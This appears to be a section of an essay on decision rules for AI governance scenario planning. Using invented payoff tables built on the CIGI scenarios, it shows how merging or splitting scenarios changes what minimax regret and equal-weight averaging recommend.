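Some AI studies come close to providing a payoff table. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Setting aside how likely each scenario is, it estimates that the future would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 55–90% more valuable than in the 2045 one, if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is therefore worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.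 These numbers could scale the columns of a payoff table, but somebody would still have to estimate how much each policy reduces the risk in each column.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does assign payoffs, but in a game between rivals racing towards AGI. A rival who responds to your choice isn't a scenario in the sense used here. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, whatever course AGI takes. It supports this advice about robustness with arguments and lessons from the Cold War.

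Duplication invariance is irrelevant to these reports because they include no scores, and so make no choice that duplicating a scenario could change. The number of scenarios listed can still influence readers, who may spread their own probabilities too evenly across them.

To fill the gap, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends evaluating AI strategies across several plausible futures, and *Rebooting AI Governance* argues for methods designed for deep uncertainty. In robust decision making, the best known of these methods, analysts use computers to stress-test strategies over a very large number of futures instead of trying to predict which one will happen (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*).

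*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal from 2026, suggests building a shared model for AI think tanks that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios. The author knew of no one doing this for AI governance. In the proposal's analogy to the board game Othello, a player would test a general strategy on billions of games, find the situations in which it fails, and watch for those instead of planning for the opponent's most likely moves. The analogy is helpful, but Othello has fixed rules and a clear winner, while in a model of AI policy someone has to decide what counts as winning and how each policy affects it.

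Thousands of scenarios would not remove the problem of how to divide the future, either. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, discuss robust satisficing, a norm that some users of these methods recommend and that roughly favours options that do well enough across a wide range of futures. If "wide range" means a large share of the scenarios, duplicates can affect which options qualify. The proposal for AI think tanks lists two kinds of Chinese blockade of Taiwan and an invasion as separate shocks. All three could cut off the supply of chips, so a model that generated each equally often would count a chip shortage three times.

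### "No regrets" is different from minimax regret

AI strategy reports often recommend "no-regrets" policies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota use the term for actions that would probably be useful in most or all scenarios, such as defending computer systems against cyberattacks. They contrast these with "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one scenario.

A no-regrets policy in this sense is better than doing nothing, whereas minimax regret compares each option with the best available option in each scenario. Suppose training officials to use AI is worth 5 points in every scenario, doing nothing is worth 0, and another policy is worth 60 in one scenario. If the government can choose only one, the training has a regret of 55 in that scenario, even though it would help in all of them. An option literally has no regret only if it is the best, or tied for best, in every scenario.

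If the government can add the training to whatever else it does, both rules recommend including it, because every plan is better in every scenario with the training than without it. No-regrets advice is therefore most useful where a decision rule is hardly needed. The rules matter when policies compete for money or political attention, or contradict each other. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments may need to start on the no-regrets policies and the necessary bets together, since acting now is cheap compared with the risks. But their bets for Stall include removing regulatory obstacles to rapid AI adoption, while their bets for Precarious Precipice include international limits on adoption. A government can prepare for both but can't fully carry out both.

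The word "most" in their definition also brings back the problem of duplicates. An action that is useful only if superintelligence arrives helps in three of the five scenarios, a majority. If Hypercompetition and Hyperpower counted as one scenario, the action would help in two of four, which is not a majority. The report numbers them 3a and 3b, so merging them would be a small change.

### A worked audit of the CIGI scenarios

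To see how the two rules handle a published list, suppose a government can make only one of these policies its priority:

- **Adoption**: remove obstacles to using AI and support workers who lose their jobs.
- **Resilience**: protect computer systems and prepare for emergencies.
- **Agreement**: work towards a treaty that could stop anyone from building superintelligence until they can control it.

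Regret compares options *within* a scenario, so the choice of option must not affect which scenario happens. But a successful treaty would prevent Rogue ASI, and Pavel and colleagues point out that export controls could affect how many actors develop AGI. The scenarios below therefore describe where the world is heading if the government adopts no new policy. The treaty's payoff under Rogue ASI includes its chance of changing that course.

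The scores are invented, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota might disagree with all of them.

| Option | Stall | Precipice | Hypercompetition | Hyperpower | Rogue ASI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption | 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Resilience | 70 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Agreement | 20 | 50 | 60 | 64 | 50 |

Agreement has the highest equal-weight average, at 48.8. Minimax regret selects Resilience, whose largest regret is 40, under Rogue ASI. The next table shows the effect of changing the list, with figures for Adoption, Resilience and Agreement in that order.

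| List | Largest regrets | Minimax regret selects | Equal-weight averages | Equal-weight average selects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The five published scenarios | 50, 40, 60 | Resilience | 36, 46, 48.8 | Agreement |
| Hypercompetition and Hyperpower merged | 50, 40, 60 | Resilience | 40, 47.5, 45.5 | Resilience |
| Stall split by cause | 50, 60, 80 | Adoption | 43.3, 50, 44 | Resilience |
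| Stall and Precipice merged | 50, 40, 35 | Agreement | 27.5, 40, 52.3 | Agreement |

Hypercompetition and Hyperpower are near-duplicates for this menu of options, since each option's payoffs in the two scenarios differ by at most 4 points. Merging them reduces the weight on controllable superintelligence enough to change the equal-weight choice. The minimax regret choice stays the same because no option has its largest regret in either scenario.

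The split of Stall comes from the CIGI report. Its executive summary says a global cyber event or another catastrophe could cause a stall, while the full scenario assumes that researchers run into obstacles. Suppose the two causes are equally likely within a stall. If the cause is research obstacles, Adoption is worth 100 and Resilience 40. If it is a catastrophe, Adoption is worth 60 and Resilience 100. Agreement is worth 20 either way. Each option's average matches its value in the original Stall column, but Resilience now has a regret of 60 when research obstacles cause the stall, and minimax regret switches to Adoption.

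Merging Stall and Precipice into "no superintelligence by 2030", with half the weight on each, makes Agreement look much safer. Its regret in the merged scenario is only 35, although it would still be 60 if progress stalled. So minimax regret selects each of the three options on at least one of these lists. If each scenario instead starts with a weight of one fifth, and splitting divides that weight while merging adds weights together, the options' averages stay at 36, 46 and 48.8 on every list, and Agreement always has the best average.

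Which scenarios count as near-duplicates also depends on the decision. Suppose a competition authority must choose between breaking up large AI companies and letting them merge. If the world is heading for Hyperpower, a break-up might be worth 60 and a merger 10, because the danger is that one company gains control of everything. If it is heading for Hypercompetition, a break-up might be worth 10 and a merger 50, because more rivals would make the race more dangerous. The better option differs between the two scenarios, so the authority needs a separate column for each.

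### A checking procedure

An analyst with a scored table can run the same audit in an afternoon.

1. **Settle the menu and the scenarios.** List every option the government could carry out, and describe each scenario by facts that none of the options can change.
2. **Compare the payoff columns.** For each pair of scenarios, find the largest difference in any option's payoff. For Hypercompetition and Hyperpower it is 4 points, and for every other pair it is at least 30.
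3. **Collapse duplicates.** Keep one copy of any exact duplicates. If two columns differ by less than the scoring error, try scoring them as one scenario and see whether the choice changes. Repeat this step whenever the menu changes.
4. **Test plausible splits.** Ask whether each scenario has a version in which some option would do much better or worse, as Stall did. Keep the payoffs consistent, so that the versions average to the original.
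5. **Test plausible merges.** Merge scenarios that another report might have combined. If the choice changes, trust the more detailed table, provided that its scores are reliable.
6. **Compare the gap with the scoring error.** Resilience leads Adoption by 10 points of regret, so the earlier bound guarantees the choice only if every score is accurate to within 2.5 points. Hardly anyone could score AI policies that precisely.
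7. **Name the deciding scenarios.** Here they are Stall and Rogue ASI. Deleting the other three would leave every option's largest regret unchanged.

As in electricity planning, the last step is probably the most informative. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the assumption behind Stall "highly unrealistic" and include the scenario to mark the lower end of the range. Yet minimax regret selects Resilience only because Stall is on the list. Without Stall, Agreement's largest regret falls from 60 to 20 and minimax regret selects Agreement. If the other four scenarios are equally likely, Stall's probability must exceed about 24% for Resilience to have a higher expected payoff than Agreement.

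An analyst who uses averages needs one more step, which is to write down each scenario's weight, with a reason, before splitting anything.

### Why the property could matter here

Researchers choose AI scenarios that are important, neglected or instructive, and add versions when there is more to discuss. The CIGI report has two versions of Hypercompetition and six of Hyperpower, counting government and company control separately. Giving each version its own column would produce eleven scenarios, eight of them with a controllable superintelligence. If the payoffs stayed the same, Agreement's lead over Resilience under equal weights would grow from 2.8 points to about 14. The number of versions doesn't indicate how likely a controllable superintelligence is, so a rule unaffected by that number has an advantage.

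The advantage of minimax regret is larger for a government that combines several reports. The four sets described above contain 22 scenarios, many of which overlap. Equal weights on all 22 would favour the futures that think tanks write about most often. Under minimax regret, a future that appears in four reports counts no more than one that appears in a single report, as long as the government scores the copies identically.

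Exact duplicates are the smaller part of the problem, since an analyst can delete them by hand. Pavel and colleagues warn that they interviewed mainly AI experts, so their scenarios may share those experts' blind spots, which no decision rule can correct.

The scores are an even bigger problem. Agreement's payoff of 50 under Rogue ASI depends on whether the United States and China would sign a treaty, whether anyone could enforce it, and whether it would come in time. If the true payoff is 30, the equal-weight average switches from Agreement to Resilience. If it is 75, minimax regret switches from Resilience to Agreement. Reasonable people could defend either number, and neither switch requires splitting or merging a scenario.
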